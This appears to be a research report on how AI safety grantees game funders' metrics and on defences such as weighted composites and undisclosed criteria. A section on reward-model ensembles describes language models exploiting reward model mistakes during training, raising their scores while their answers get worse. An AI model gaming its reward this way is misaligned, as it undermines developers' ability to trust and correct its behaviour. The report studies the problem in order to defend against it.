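# Evaluation designs that resist gaming by AI safety grantees

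## How grantees can game a funder's measures, and what would count as a defence

AI safety is research, policy work and advocacy that tries to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Philanthropic donors fund much of it through grants, and they want each grant to lower the risk of such harm. Nobody can observe how much risk a grant removed, so funders judge grantees (organisations or people that receive or apply for grants) by proxy metrics. These are things funders can observe and use in place of risk reduction itself, such as papers, citations, meetings with officials, press coverage and former trainees in influential jobs. Gaming is effort that raises a grantee's score on these metrics without raising the value that the funder wants the score to track.

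Writers on measurement and philanthropy have proposed several defences. A funder can judge by many weak metrics at once, so that no single one is worth inflating. It can keep its criteria secret, or change the criteria or the evaluators between rounds. It can ask for a theory of change (a written chain of steps from the grantee's activities to the intended result) and settle it before it pays the grant. It can also audit the work afterwards, or reward grantees who admit that something failed. Most of the strong evidence on these designs comes from fields outside AI safety where someone can eventually measure the outcome.

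### Who funds AI safety in 2026

Institutional funders gave AI safety a little over half a billion dollars in 2025, and their plans and half-year totals suggest they will give more than $1.5 billion in 2026. Both totals are rough because some funders publish little and some money is counted twice when one funder gives through another. Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025), which mainly spends the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave about $400 million in 2025 and may give $1 billion in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, moved about $60 million in 2025 and is on course to move several times that in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation gave the field nothing in 2025 and may give $250 million in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes about $30 million a year, mostly from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, through its S-Process,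 in which several evaluators each assign values to the applicants.

A grantee has far more money at stake when Coefficient evaluates it than when a Manifund regrantor does, because Coefficient's grants are much larger. Coefficient made 226 public grants in 2025, averaging about $1.8 million. Manifund, an open platform where individual regrantors make quick decisions, made 234 grants totalling about $6 million, or roughly $26,000 each.

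Much larger sums may follow. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the company's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price, and that many of its 5,300 employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring. The company will also put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in donation matching, which ran at three dollars to one for early hires.

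Nobody knows how much of this will reach AI safety grantees. Anthropic has said that much of its safety research will stay inside the company and that the new fund is for other kinds of giving. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (March 2026) predicted that staff money would go to political campaigns and global health charities as well as safety groups. AsiaOne cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the valuations of leading US AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. If even 5% of that went to AI safety, the field's budget would roughly double.

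### Why funders use proxies

A funder of malaria nets can count infections in the villages that received them and learn over time which grants worked. A funder of AI safety has nothing comparable to count. If the catastrophe it fears happens, it will be too late to redirect any grants, and if it never happens, nobody can tell which grants helped. Policy work is even harder to evaluate because results take years, several organisations usually push for the same bill, and a group that publicly claims credit for a law may annoy the officials who passed it. People in the field also disagree about which results are good. Donors who disagree about whether slowing AI development would reduce risk will judge the same legislative victory in opposite ways.

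Donors are aware of the problem. Future Matters, a Berlin think tank, found that 13 of 22 major donors could not tell whether AI governance work achieves anything. All 22 "earn to give", meaning they take well-paid jobs in order to donate, and four of the six who worked at leading AI companies were among the 13. The sample is small. Future Matters is also partly funded by grants in this area, including $301,600 from Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs give. It therefore has some interest in how donors see governance work, though a finding that they doubt its value does not obviously serve that interest. Philanthropic funders in general rarely check on grants after paying them out. Even GiveWell, known for its rigour, only began to look back at its own grants in 2025.

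So funders use proxies, which vary with the work. Researchers can point to papers and citations, and think tanks to an invitation to testify or a draft law that uses one of their definitions. Advocacy groups count a bill's co-sponsors. Training programmes count alumni in relevant jobs. MATS, which trains new AI safety researchers, reports that over 80% of its alumni now work full-time in the field. Founders Pledge, explaining a grant to defend Britain's AI safety policy, notes that the grantee's newsroom had already placed coverage in *The Times*, the *Financial Times* and the *Guardian*, and on BBC Radio.

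Some of these measures are closer than others to what the funder cares about. A published recommendation lowers the risk of disaster only if an official reads it, a government adopts it, a regulator enforces it, and a company changes its behaviour as a result. In an August 2026 post, an adviser to large donors described a grantee whose report presented 20 policy recommendations as a success. When the adviser pressed, the grantee replied that only four had been even partly implemented. The adviser did not name the field, so the case may not come from AI safety, and four out of 20 may be a respectable result. But the grantee's report gave the donor the count of 20, which would have been the same if governments had ignored every recommendation.

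Proxies further along the chain can mislead too. A participant in the discussion of that post recalled an organisation which reported that someone it had placed in government had written the memo for the US National Security Council on an AI safety decision. About a week earlier, the administration had done the opposite of what the memo recommended.

### What gaming is and is not

Under the definition above, a grantee games a score when its effort raises the score without raising the value it is meant to measure. If an evaluator's general impression decides who gets money, that impression counts as a score even though it isn't a number, and a grantee can game it with a polished proposal or the right vocabulary.

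Many activities raise both a grantee's score and the value of its work. A think tank that rewrites a dense report in plain English may please its funder and also help a minister understand it. Gaming is only the part of the rise in score that exceeds the rise in value. A useful test is to ask what the grantee would do if the score didn't affect its funding. For example, a researcher has gamed a count of papers if they publish three short ones because the funder is counting, when they would otherwise have published one long one.

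Fraud differs from gaming because it involves false statements. A grantee that invents meetings with legislators commits fraud, but one that books forty ten-minute meetings with junior staffers and reports forty meetings has told the truth. A funder can catch fraud by checking facts, but that would not expose the second grantee, or the 20 recommendations, which were presumably real.

Honest error also inflates scores. A team may believe that its method makes AI systems safer, convince an evaluator, and be wrong. Because the team would have done the same work with no funder watching, changing the incentives would not have prevented the mistake, but better evaluation might have.

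Gaming is hardest to distinguish from sincere agreement. Suppose a funder favours research on testing dangerous capabilities, and two applicants propose it, one because she has long thought it important and the other because he has noticed what gets funded. Only the second is gaming the funder, but their applications may be identical, and the difference would show only in what each did without the incentive. Sincere agreement has its own dangers. Transformer points out that many organisations that monitor companies like Anthropic employ people who share a worldview with Anthropic's staff. If that worldview is mistaken, the funding will be mistaken too, and a defence against gaming would not help because nobody is pretending.

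### Goodhart's law and the two-task problem

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. People now usually shorten this to the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The social scientist Donald Campbell similarly argued that heavy use of a social indicator tends to corrupt both the indicator and the activity it monitors. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind such failures.

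Regressional Goodhart occurs because any proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so a funder that picks the highest scorers also selects for luck. If it backs the ten most-cited research teams of the year, their next papers will probably do less well, even if no team tried to game the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that no choice of metric avoids this.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails outside it. A policy group that meets legislators twenty times a year may well have more influence than one that meets them five times, but a group that meets them four hundred times would not necessarily have twenty times the influence of the group that meets them twenty times.

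In causal Goodhart, the funder's own action breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Good research tends to attract press coverage, but if the funder pays for a press officer, coverage goes up without the research getting better.

Gaming is a form of adversarial Goodhart, in which another person knows which metric the funder uses and acts on it for their own reasons. The standard example, which may be a legend, is the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras.

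A funder whose top-rated grantees disappoint cannot conclude that they gamed their scores, because grantees who scored well by luck would disappoint too. To distinguish gaming from luck, the funder needs to compare these grantees with others who faced a weaker or different incentive.

Grantees can also game a measure without padding their output. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed how an employer should pay someone who divides effort between two tasks when the employer can measure only one of them. If effort on one task leaves less for the other, a bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one, and a bigger bonus draws away more. When the unmeasured task matters enough, the best contract may be a flat salary. Teachers who are paid more for higher test scores, for example, have reason to neglect whatever the test leaves out. An AI policy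 group faces the same choice between writing papers, which its funder can count, and advising officials in private, which it often cannot mention. If the group moves staff from advice to papers, it is gaming the measure when its score rises but the total value of its work does not, even if every paper is sound.

### A model of the score

A simple model shows how much damage to expect. Let *q* be a grantee's quality, on the scale of the value that the funder cares about. Let *g* be its gaming capacity, meaning how much it can inflate its score per unit of stakes, and let *b* be the stakes, meaning how much money or standing depends on the score. Then

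score = *q* + *b* × *g*

The idea comes from Frankel and Kartik's *Muddled Information* (2019), which distinguishes an agent's "natural action", the one it would take if it had nobody to impress, from its "gaming ability", its ability to push that action upwards. The paper shows that as the stakes rise, the agent's actual action reveals more about its gaming ability and less about its natural action.

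Suppose a careful laboratory has *q* = 1 and *g* = 0, and a well-connected group has *q* = 0 and *g* = 1. The laboratory wins by 1 to 0.5 at stakes of 0.5, the two tie at stakes of 1, and the group wins by 2 to 1 at stakes of 2, although neither has become better or worse at its work.

Suppose that, across all applicants, quality and gaming capacity are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a variance of 1 + *b*² and a covariance with quality of 1, so the correlation between score and quality is 1/√(1 + *b*²). The last column below gives the average quality of the top-scoring tenth of applicants, in standard deviations above the mean, assuming that both traits are also normally distributed.

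| Stakes (*b*) | Correlation of score with quality | Correlation of score with gaming capacity | Average quality of the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 1.57 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

At stakes of 2, the funder selects grantees mostly for their ability to game the score, and gets less than half the quality it would get from an ungamed score.

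Gaming distorts the ranking because some grantees are better at it than others. If every grantee could inflate its score equally, the order would stay the same, though some work would be wasted. The damage also depends on whether good grantees are good at gaming. If the correlation between the two traits is 0.5, the score at stakes of 1 still correlates with quality at 0.87; if it is −0.5, the score correlates with quality at only 0.50. A negative correlation may be more realistic in a field where a large organisation can afford a communications team and an independent researcher cannot, but no one has measured it. Real scores also contain noise. If luck contributes as much variance as quality does, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71 without gaming and drops to 0.58 at stakes of 1, so gaming does less damage when the measure was poor to begin with.

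One defence is for the funder to commit in advance to giving the data less weight than they seem to deserve. Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) shows that this works best for someone who must match an allocation to each applicant's natural action. Suppose a funder sets each grant at a weight *w* times the score, plus a constant, and applicants inflate their scores by *w* × *g*. With the same independent traits as before, the average squared error is (*w* − 1)² + *w*⁴. A funder that takes scores at face value (*w* = 1) has an error of 1, the same as if it ignored the scores and gave everyone the same grant. A funder that keeps re-estimating the weight from fresh data settles at about 0.68, with an error of 0.32. Committing to a weight of about 0.59 instead reduces the error to 0.29.

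The last step gains little and is hard to stick to, because once the scores are in, the data justify a weight of about 0.74 and the funder will be tempted to use it. Frankel and Kartik add that a bank that underuses credit scores merely puts itself at a disadvantage to other banks, so the commitment suits someone with market power. Coefficient may have enough market power in AI safety, but a small fund probably does not.

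The model leaves out a lot. It treats all inflation as waste, although some of what grantees do to please a funder is useful, and it has only one round, so nobody can learn from earlier rounds.

### Does more money mean more gaming?

The inflow of money from AI company staff will probably raise the stakes, because larger grants will depend on each judgement. Evaluators are also scarce. A former grantmaker estimated in March 2026 that between 30 and 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants full-time, which at this year's totals makes each of them responsible for tens of millions of dollars. With that workload, they have to rely on whatever they can check quickly. Many of the new donors will have no grantmaking experience, and according to a commentary in Fortune (2026), some of the newly rich give to the first credible organisation with a compelling pitch. New donors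 will also look at the same track records that existing funders use. Frankel and Kartik show that adding an audience can make an action less informative to the existing audience, because the agent has more reason to inflate it.

Others in the field think scarce money leads to more gaming than plentiful money. They argue that each rejection makes an applicant a little less idealistic. The applicant starts to wonder what grantmakers want and drifts towards it, without believing it is the best thing to work on. On this view, gaming increases with the number of rejections, which is highest when money is short. If everyone had a guaranteed income, people would do the work they thought best.

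This seems right as far as it goes, and it is consistent with the model, in which the stakes are the amount of money that depends on a slightly better score, not the total available. That amount falls if new money lets funders accept nearly every competent applicant. It rises if the money goes into bigger grants for the highest-rated organisations, or attracts enough new applicants to keep rejection common. Money is not the only constraint at present, since the same former grantmaker saw proposals that plausibly deserved funding fail, or wait too long, because nobody had time to evaluate them. A field can therefore have plentiful money and frequent rejections at once, and this looks like the most likely outcome for the next year or two. Nobody appears to have compared how AI safety applicants behave when funding is scarce and when it is plentiful.

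### Where the defences come from

Several of the designs come from a list in *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023), which covers metrics of all kinds, with academic hiring and schools among its main examples. Diversification means using several measures, each of which may be only loosely related to the goal. This makes gaming harder unless all the measures share a weakness. For example, pupils who cheat can raise their test scores in every subject. Secrecy means not telling participants the metric. It works when they understand the general goal anyway, but it wears off as they infer the metric from who gets rewarded, so Manheim recommends using a secret metric once and then changing it. Randomisation leaves part of the metric or its weighting to chance, so the return on effort spent on any one component is uncertain. Post hoc specification means choosing the metric after the work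 is done.

That last strategy is hard to reconcile with pre-registration, which means fixing predictions and measures in writing, with a date, before work begins. A funder that chooses its measures afterwards gives grantees no target to game, but it can also pick measures that justify whatever it already wanted to do. Manheim sees this danger and suggests that the funder only drop or reweight parts of a set announced in advance, or let an uninvolved third party choose. He also allows for not measuring at all where a metric would distort more than it improves. The article is a perspective piece that argues from examples and does not test any of the strategies, so it is weak evidence that the designs work, though a good source of them.

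### What would show that a defence works

A design works if it narrows the gap between grantees' scores and an independently measured outcome, compared with a group that the funder judged in some other way. The measurement is independent if the people making it have not seen the scores and nobody's grant depends on what they find. Otherwise, grantees could game the outcome too. The comparison group is needed because the gap can widen or narrow for many other reasons, including luck.

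Suppose a funder randomly divides its policy grantees into two groups and tells one to expect an audit. Two years later, outside reviewers count how many of each grantee's proposals a government has adopted. If scores correlate with adoption at 0.71 in the ordinary group and 0.89 in the group expecting an audit, the audit has had the same effect as cutting the stakes from 1 to 0.5. By the usual statistical conventions, detecting a difference that large would take about 50 grantees in each group. Detecting an improvement from 0.71 to 0.80 would take more than 300 in each, and Coefficient, the largest funder in the field, made only 226 public AI safety grants in all of 2025. A single AI safety funder could therefore confirm a large effect with about a year's grants, but would probably miss a moderate one.

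Other kinds of evidence count for less. A fall in scores after a funder announces audits may mean that grantees have stopped inflating them, or that they are getting less done. Grantees' and evaluators' opinions of a new procedure show only whether they like it. A formal model shows that a design could work if people behave as the model assumes. Results from medicine or education can meet the full standard, because researchers there can measure health or learning, but they apply to AI safety only to the extent that the stakes and the opportunities for gaming are similar. In AI safety, the best available outcome is usually an intermediate one, such as whether a provision became law or whether another laboratory could replicate a result. Even if a design makes scores match that outcome, the outcome may not have reduced any risk.

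Every defence also has drawbacks, which a funder should weigh against the improvement. Defences take up the time of grantees and of evaluators, of whom there are only a few dozen. Even a simple yearly report against agreed indicators is estimated to take a grantee anywhere from under ten minutes to more than half a day, and an organisation with six funders may do it six times. People who do not know what a funder wants may hold back effort, or waste it preparing for criteria the funder never applies. Grantees may bear more risk: a scoring rule with a random element may do no harm to a large institute but force a group of three with two months' salaries in the bank to close. A procedure can also be unfair, or look unfair, which matters even when it picks good projects. Secret criteria favour applicants with friends among the evaluators, and applicants who suspect this may not apply again.

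## Judging grantees by several weak metrics at once

A funder that cannot find one good metric can use several weak ones. The argument for this assumes that every available metric is flawed, but in different ways. For example, a grantee can raise its count of papers by padding and its count of press mentions by being good at publicity. The argument also assumes that inflating all of the metrics is harder than inflating one. If these assumptions hold, the average of the metrics should track the quality of a grantee's work better than any one of them does.

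Few AI safety funders would dispute the premise that their metrics are flawed. The other two premises are less certain, and both are false when a single activity raises every metric at once.

### When averaging helps

The score model extends easily to several metrics. Suppose a funder averages *m* of them, and each equals the grantee's quality plus the stakes *b* times a gaming capacity specific to that metric. Let *ρ* be the correlation, across grantees, between any two of these capacities. It is 0 if skill at getting into newspapers goes with no particular skill at collecting citations, and 1 if the groups that are best at one are equally good at the other. Averaging shrinks only the part of the gaming that differs between metrics, so

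correlation of the average with quality = 1/√(1 + *b*²(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*m*))

At stakes of 1, this gives:

| Number of metrics | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = 0.3 | *ρ* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.79 |

Five metrics are a large improvement on one if the capacities are independent. But if *ρ* is 0.6, five metrics are equivalent to about one and a half independent ones, and a funder could not get past 0.79 however many metrics it added.

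The formula assumes that a grantee inflates each metric as much as it would inflate a sole metric. That is too pessimistic if each metric takes separate work to inflate. When five metrics have equal weight, inflating one by a point adds only a fifth of a point to the average, so the grantee has a fifth of the incentive to do it. If it inflates each metric a fifth as much, the correlation rises to 0.99, even with *ρ* at 0.6. But this gain disappears if the same work inflates all five metrics, because that work raises the average by as much as it would raise a sole metric.

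In AI safety, one effort often raises several metrics. A good communications team gets a group's reports into newspapers, where researchers and officials see them, so citations and invitations to testify go up along with press mentions. A network of friends has much the same effect, because people who trained together cite one another's papers, write one another's references and suggest one another for panels and jobs. It seems very unlikely that *ρ* is 0 for AI safety grantees, though nobody has measured it and 0.6 is only an illustration.

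In this model, at stakes of 1, two metrics correlate with each other at 0.5 if grantees' gaming capacities are independent and at 0.8 if *ρ* is 0.6. The average of the two metrics is a worse guide to quality in the second case, even though funders tend to find agreement between metrics reassuring.

Averaging removes luck better than it removes gaming. Suppose luck adds as much variance to each metric as quality does, and is independent across metrics. With *ρ* at 0.6, averaging five metrics instead of using one raises the correlation with quality from 0.58 to 0.73, but luck accounts for about 70% of the variance removed. A funder whose judgements improve after adding metrics may therefore have done little about gaming.

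Using several metrics can also help with the two-task problem. A funder that counts a policy group's papers can ask officials whether the group's private advice was useful. This works even if *ρ* is high, but only for tasks the funder can observe somehow.

### How much weight each metric should get

An equally weighted average of metrics can correlate less with quality than the best metric does alone. Suppose a funder uses two metrics, press mentions and wording adopted in law, at stakes of 1. Grantees' capacities to game them are independent, with a standard deviation of 2 for press mentions and 0.5 for adopted wording. Used alone, press mentions would correlate with quality at 0.45 and adopted wording at 0.89. Their equal average correlates at 0.70, so adding press mentions to adopted wording makes the funder's score worse. The best possible weights put 94% on adopted wording and raise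 the correlation to 0.90, barely higher than for adopted wording alone.

Weights based on which metrics went with good results in past grants overstate the value of metrics that are easy to inflate, because less money depended on them then. Frankel and Kartik advise committing to a lower weight than the one that best fits the inflated data, though their advice concerns a single metric. Some cut is always worth making because the fit is at its peak at that weight, so a small cut barely worsens it but reduces inflation straight away.

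The right size for the cut depends on how much inflation varies across grantees compared with quality. Suppose uninflated data would justify a weight of 1, and quality and gaming capacity are independent. If inflation at a weight of 1 would vary half as much as quality, the best weight is 0.77. If the two would vary equally, the best weight is 0.59, as in the earlier example, and if inflation would vary twice as much, it is 0.42.

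The exception is when weaker grantees are better at gaming, because inflation then brings their scores closer to those of stronger grantees. If the gaming is mild, the funder should respond more strongly to differences in score than it would if the scores were uninflated. With a correlation of −0.5 between quality and gaming capacity, this applies when inflation varies less than a quarter as much as quality.

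*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) extends this kind of model to several features, each of which people can distort with some effort. The most accurate scoring rule underweights some features to discourage distortion and overweights others so that the score stays right on average.

A better composite can also attract more gaming. A funder that trusts a score more will let more money depend on it, so grantees gain more from each point of inflation. Gans and Kominers (2026), in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, find that improving a metric can backfire in this way when payment follows estimated quality, but always reduces average gaming when evaluators award a fixed number of places by rank. Composites therefore suit a fellowship with twenty places better than a fund that sizes each grant by its opinion of the grantee.

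*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) uses a simulation to show how badly a combination of metrics can perform when its weights come from past data. The simulated policymaker predicts an outcome from three behaviours, one of which is both the most informative and the easiest to change. A standard regression puts nearly all the weight on that behaviour. Its average squared error is 0.25 on the old data and about 4,200 once people respond to the rule. Re-estimating the weights on the new data does not solve the problem, because people adapt to each new rule and the error swings between roughly 1,500 and 4,200. A rule that allows for gaming from the start has an error of 7.3 on the old data and 6.9 in use. The three economists designed the simulation to show a severe case, but they also tested the idea on real people.

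### The Kenyan field experiment

Björkegren and colleagues worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, to build a smartphone app like those of Kenyan digital lenders. These lenders set credit limits partly by how applicants use their phones, and borrowers have learned to adjust their phone use in response. The app recorded more than 1,000 indicators, such as numbers of calls and texts, battery level and time spent near certain places. Each week, the researchers paid 1,557 adults in the Nairobi area with smartphones according to randomly assigned rules.

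In some weeks, participants received a flat payment, which showed how they normally used their phones. In others, the app paid for one behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers compared these weeks to estimate how hard each behaviour was to inflate. Outgoing calls were about 14 times as hard to inflate as outgoing texts. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to shift their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

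The main test came in the last stage. The app offered up to 1,000 shillings a week if it "guessed" that the participant had a certain characteristic, such as a high income or a high score on an intelligence test. The researchers already knew the answer from a survey or from the participant's first week of phone use, so they could compare each payment with the correct amount. They set the payments using two kinds of rule, each based on at most three behaviours. The ordinary rule came from LASSO, a standard regression method that discards weak predictors, and ignored gaming. The adjusted rule used estimates of how hard each behaviour was to inflate to predict how people would respond.

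For income, the ordinary rule rewarded outgoing calls and incoming texts and penalised outgoing texts. The adjusted rule kept most of the reward for calls and cut the penalty on outgoing texts by almost three quarters. It also replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which are harder to manipulate. Some participants were told only which characteristic the app was meant to detect, while others saw the whole formula and a calculator showing what they would earn.

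The table gives the typical error in the weekly payments, averaged over all the characteristics.

| Condition | Ordinary rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Normal phone use, no incentive | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Participants did not see the formula | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Participants saw the formula | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The adjusted rule's error was 11% smaller than the other rule's when the formula was disclosed, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.021). The two rules performed about equally well when the formula was hidden. The adjustment raised the error by only about 2% when nobody had a reason to game the rule.

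Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%. Disclosing the formula and switching to the adjusted rule at the same time would leave the error only 9.3% above that of the hidden ordinary rule. By this estimate, reweighting removed 59% of the error that disclosure added, with a standard error of 19 percentage points. Hiding the formula still gave the most accurate payments, though each rule ran for only a week, which gave participants little time to work out a hidden formula.

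These estimates have changed between drafts. In *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023) estimated the cost of transparency at 17% for the ordinary rule and 6% for the adjusted one. The choice of characteristics also favoured the method. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain in the latest online appendix that they preferred characteristics for which the two rules differed clearly, so their sample may be unusually sensitive to manipulation. The phone data were also weak predictors to begin with, explaining only about 3% of the variation in income.

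The experiment is good evidence that weights should reflect how easily people can inflate each metric. It does not show that several metrics work better than one, because the researchers did not compare rules by the number of behaviours they used. The researchers also knew the true answer for each participant and could pay people at random to inflate one metric at a time, advantages that an AI safety funder lacks.

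A funder could instead ask people how easily each metric can be manipulated. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 respondents, mostly recruited online, to guess how Kenyans would change their phone use if paid. The costs implied by these guesses correlated with the measured costs at only 0.30. In simulations, weights based on the guesses still removed most of the avoidable error in predicting income, but made almost no difference for intelligence. It might therefore be worth spending an afternoon asking former grantees and communications staff how they would raise each metric.

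### Teacher evaluation in American schools

The most expensive attempt to judge people by a composite measure had disappointing results. Starting in 2009, the Gates Foundation's Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching helped three American school districts and four charter school networks rate their teachers. Each site combined lesson observations, scored against a written rubric, with growth in pupils' test scores, and some added surveys of pupils or parents. The schools were meant to use the ratings in decisions about hiring, training, pay, promotion and dismissal. The programme cost $575 million, of which the foundation paid about $212 million.

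Stecher, Holtzman, Garet and colleagues evaluated the programme for the research organisation RAND in *Improving Teaching Effectiveness* (2018). By 2015, pupils at participating sites were not doing dramatically better than pupils at similar sites outside the programme. Low-income minority pupils, whom the programme was particularly meant to help, had no better access to effective teachers than other pupils. Most sites became less likely to keep ineffective teachers but no more likely to keep effective ones.

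Gaming probably does not explain this. One outcome RAND measured was test achievement, and test scores were also part of the composite. If teachers had gamed the composite by drilling pupils for the tests, the programme would, if anything, have looked better than it was.

Lenient evaluators are a more likely part of the explanation. The sites rated very few teachers as poor, which was common in the United States at the time. Kraft and Gilmour's *Revisiting the Widget Effect* (2017) compiled ratings from 24 states with reformed evaluation systems. In most of them, fewer than 1% of teachers received the lowest rating. In one urban district, evaluators believed that more than three times as many teachers were below "proficient" as they had rated below it. When nearly everyone gets the same mark on one component, that component hardly affects the ranking, whatever its official weight. References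 for grantees may have the same problem, since few referees write bad ones.

The comparison was also imperfect, because many other districts were introducing similar evaluations at the time. Schools dismissed few teachers, so even accurate ratings would have changed little. Stecher and colleagues could not determine whether the results were due to incomplete implementation, outside influences, too little time or a mistaken theory. The case is weak evidence about whether composites resist gaming, but it shows that a funder can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on measurement and get little for it if nobody gives low marks or acts on them.

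### Groups of reward models

Machine-learning researchers tested a version of the same defence in 2023. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores answers by predicting how much people would like them. The language model learns to produce high-scoring answers, but with enough training it starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and its scores keep rising while its answers get worse. One proposed remedy was to score each answer with an ensemble of several reward models.

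In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar, Kirk and Krueger found that scoring a language model's answers with several reward models could work well. They used a larger model as a stand-in for true human preferences, so they could see when scores stopped matching quality. When they picked the best of many candidate answers, cautious rules, such as using the lowest score any reward model gave an answer, almost eliminated this mismatch and improved results by up to 70%. In reinforcement learning, where the language model adapts to the scores, the cautious rules reduced the mismatch.

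The same year, *Helping or Herding?*, by Eisenstein and colleagues, reported less encouraging results. Ensembles did better than single reward models, but language models still produced answers that every member overrated. Reward models that shared their early training tended to make the same mistakes, and ensembles whose members had separate early training did better. Even these members shared some errors, because they had all learned from the same kind of preference data.

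Later work suggests that it is hard to get diversity by choosing different suppliers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

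Reward models differ from grant metrics in many ways, and a language model in training tries far more answers than a grantee could submit proposals. But in both cases, the benefit of combining several scores depends on how each one is produced. A funder that takes five indicators from a grantee's own annual report has something like five reward models with the same early training.

### A sample set for an AI governance group

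Donors' advisers and others in the field have suggested many indicators for groups that work on AI policy. The table lists six, each with an easy way to inflate it and someone outside the group who could confirm the group's claim.

| Indicator | A cheap way to inflate it | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Government reports and consultation responses that cite the group | Respond to every consultation, however minor | Anyone, from published documents |
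| Invitations to give formal evidence | Ask committee staff for an invitation | The committee |
| Briefing requests from senior officials that the group did not solicit | Ask a friendly official to send an email | The official |
| Former staff in government or standards bodies | Hire people who are already on their way there | The employer |
| Wording in a bill or law that comes from a named publication | Publish wording that the drafters already favour | Anyone who compares the texts and dates |
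| Provisions the group worked for that survive into the final law | Back provisions that are safe already | Legislative staff |

A group with good friends in government could raise the first four of the six indicators without doing better work. Suppose those four share a single gaming capacity, and the two legislative indicators each have their own. At stakes of 1, an equal average of all six then correlates with quality at 0.82. If the funder instead averages the first four into one number and gives equal weight to that number and each legislative indicator, the correlation rises to 0.87 with no new data.

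Using only the legislative indicators would make a funder's evaluation more dependent on luck. Whether a provision survives depends on elections, other lobbyists and what else is in the bill, and in most years a small group will have no law to cite. If luck contributed four times as much variance to the last indicator as quality did, and gaming contributed a quarter as much as quality, the indicator would correlate with quality at 0.44, about the same as the easily inflated press mentions in the earlier example. The indicators that depend on contacts should therefore keep some weight, because they at least produce a reading every year.

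The funder should also choose indicators it can confirm without the grantee's help. For example, with a few phone calls it can ask three officials whether a group's briefing changed anything. The group has less influence over their answers than over its own report, but the group can still choose which officials to name, so the funder should find some of them itself.

### What several metrics cost

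Checking six indicators once for each of Coefficient's 226 public grants of 2025 would take one person about 34 weeks of full-time work, assuming an hour for each of the 1,356 checks. If the funder skips the checks, extra indicators may make its judgements worse. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a 2013 study by Niehaus and colleagues of programmes for the poor. The study found that where corrupt officials ran the programme, additional indicators of poverty could worsen targeting because eligibility became harder to verify.

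Funders could save grantees work by agreeing on a common set of indicators, as some people in the field have proposed. But then more of a grantee's income would depend on the same few numbers. If that doubled the stakes from 1 to 2, the correlation between quality and an average of five metrics with *ρ* at 0.6 would fall from 0.77 to 0.52. Funders could collect data together but weigh the results differently, which would keep most of the saving.

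Grantees are likely to dispute how the metrics are weighted. If one group excels at research that governments cite and another at getting provisions into law, the weights determine which scores higher. The lenders that Björkegren and colleagues imitated can fit their weights to repayment records, but an AI safety funder has no record of risk reduced, so grantees who object to its weights will often have a reasonable case. Large organisations have more time to argue theirs. Hiding the weights would make lobbying harder but leave grantees unsure what the funder wants. Adding evaluators would help only if they looked at something besides the same six numbers.

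A composite also penalises groups that do only one thing, even if they do it very well. A three-person group that writes the best technical standards in the field and does nothing else might score 4 on one indicator and 0 on the other five. Its average would be 0.67, below that of an unremarkable group that scores 1 on everything. The specialists would score 0 under the cautious rule that worked for reward models, which counts only the lowest score. They could raise their score by hiring a press officer and answering a few consultations, but this would take time from the standards. A funder could instead score each group only on the indicators that suit its work, but every applicant would then argue for the ones on which it does best.

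## Keeping the criteria undisclosed

Once grantees know which metrics a funder uses, they can target them, even if the metrics are well chosen. A funder can make this harder by withholding its criteria. It can write them down and keep them secret, as examiners do with exam questions. It can publish a list of possible criteria and, once the work is finished, draw at random which ones count. Or it can let its evaluators use their own judgment, without stated criteria.

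With a random draw, grantees know everything except the result, and the funder can show afterwards that it followed the rule. If the criteria are secret, grantees have only a general idea of the goal, but the funder can publish the criteria after the round. A funder that relies on unstated judgement has nothing to publish afterwards. Most of the theory concerns random draws, but AI safety funders seem to rely mainly on something closer to unstated judgement.

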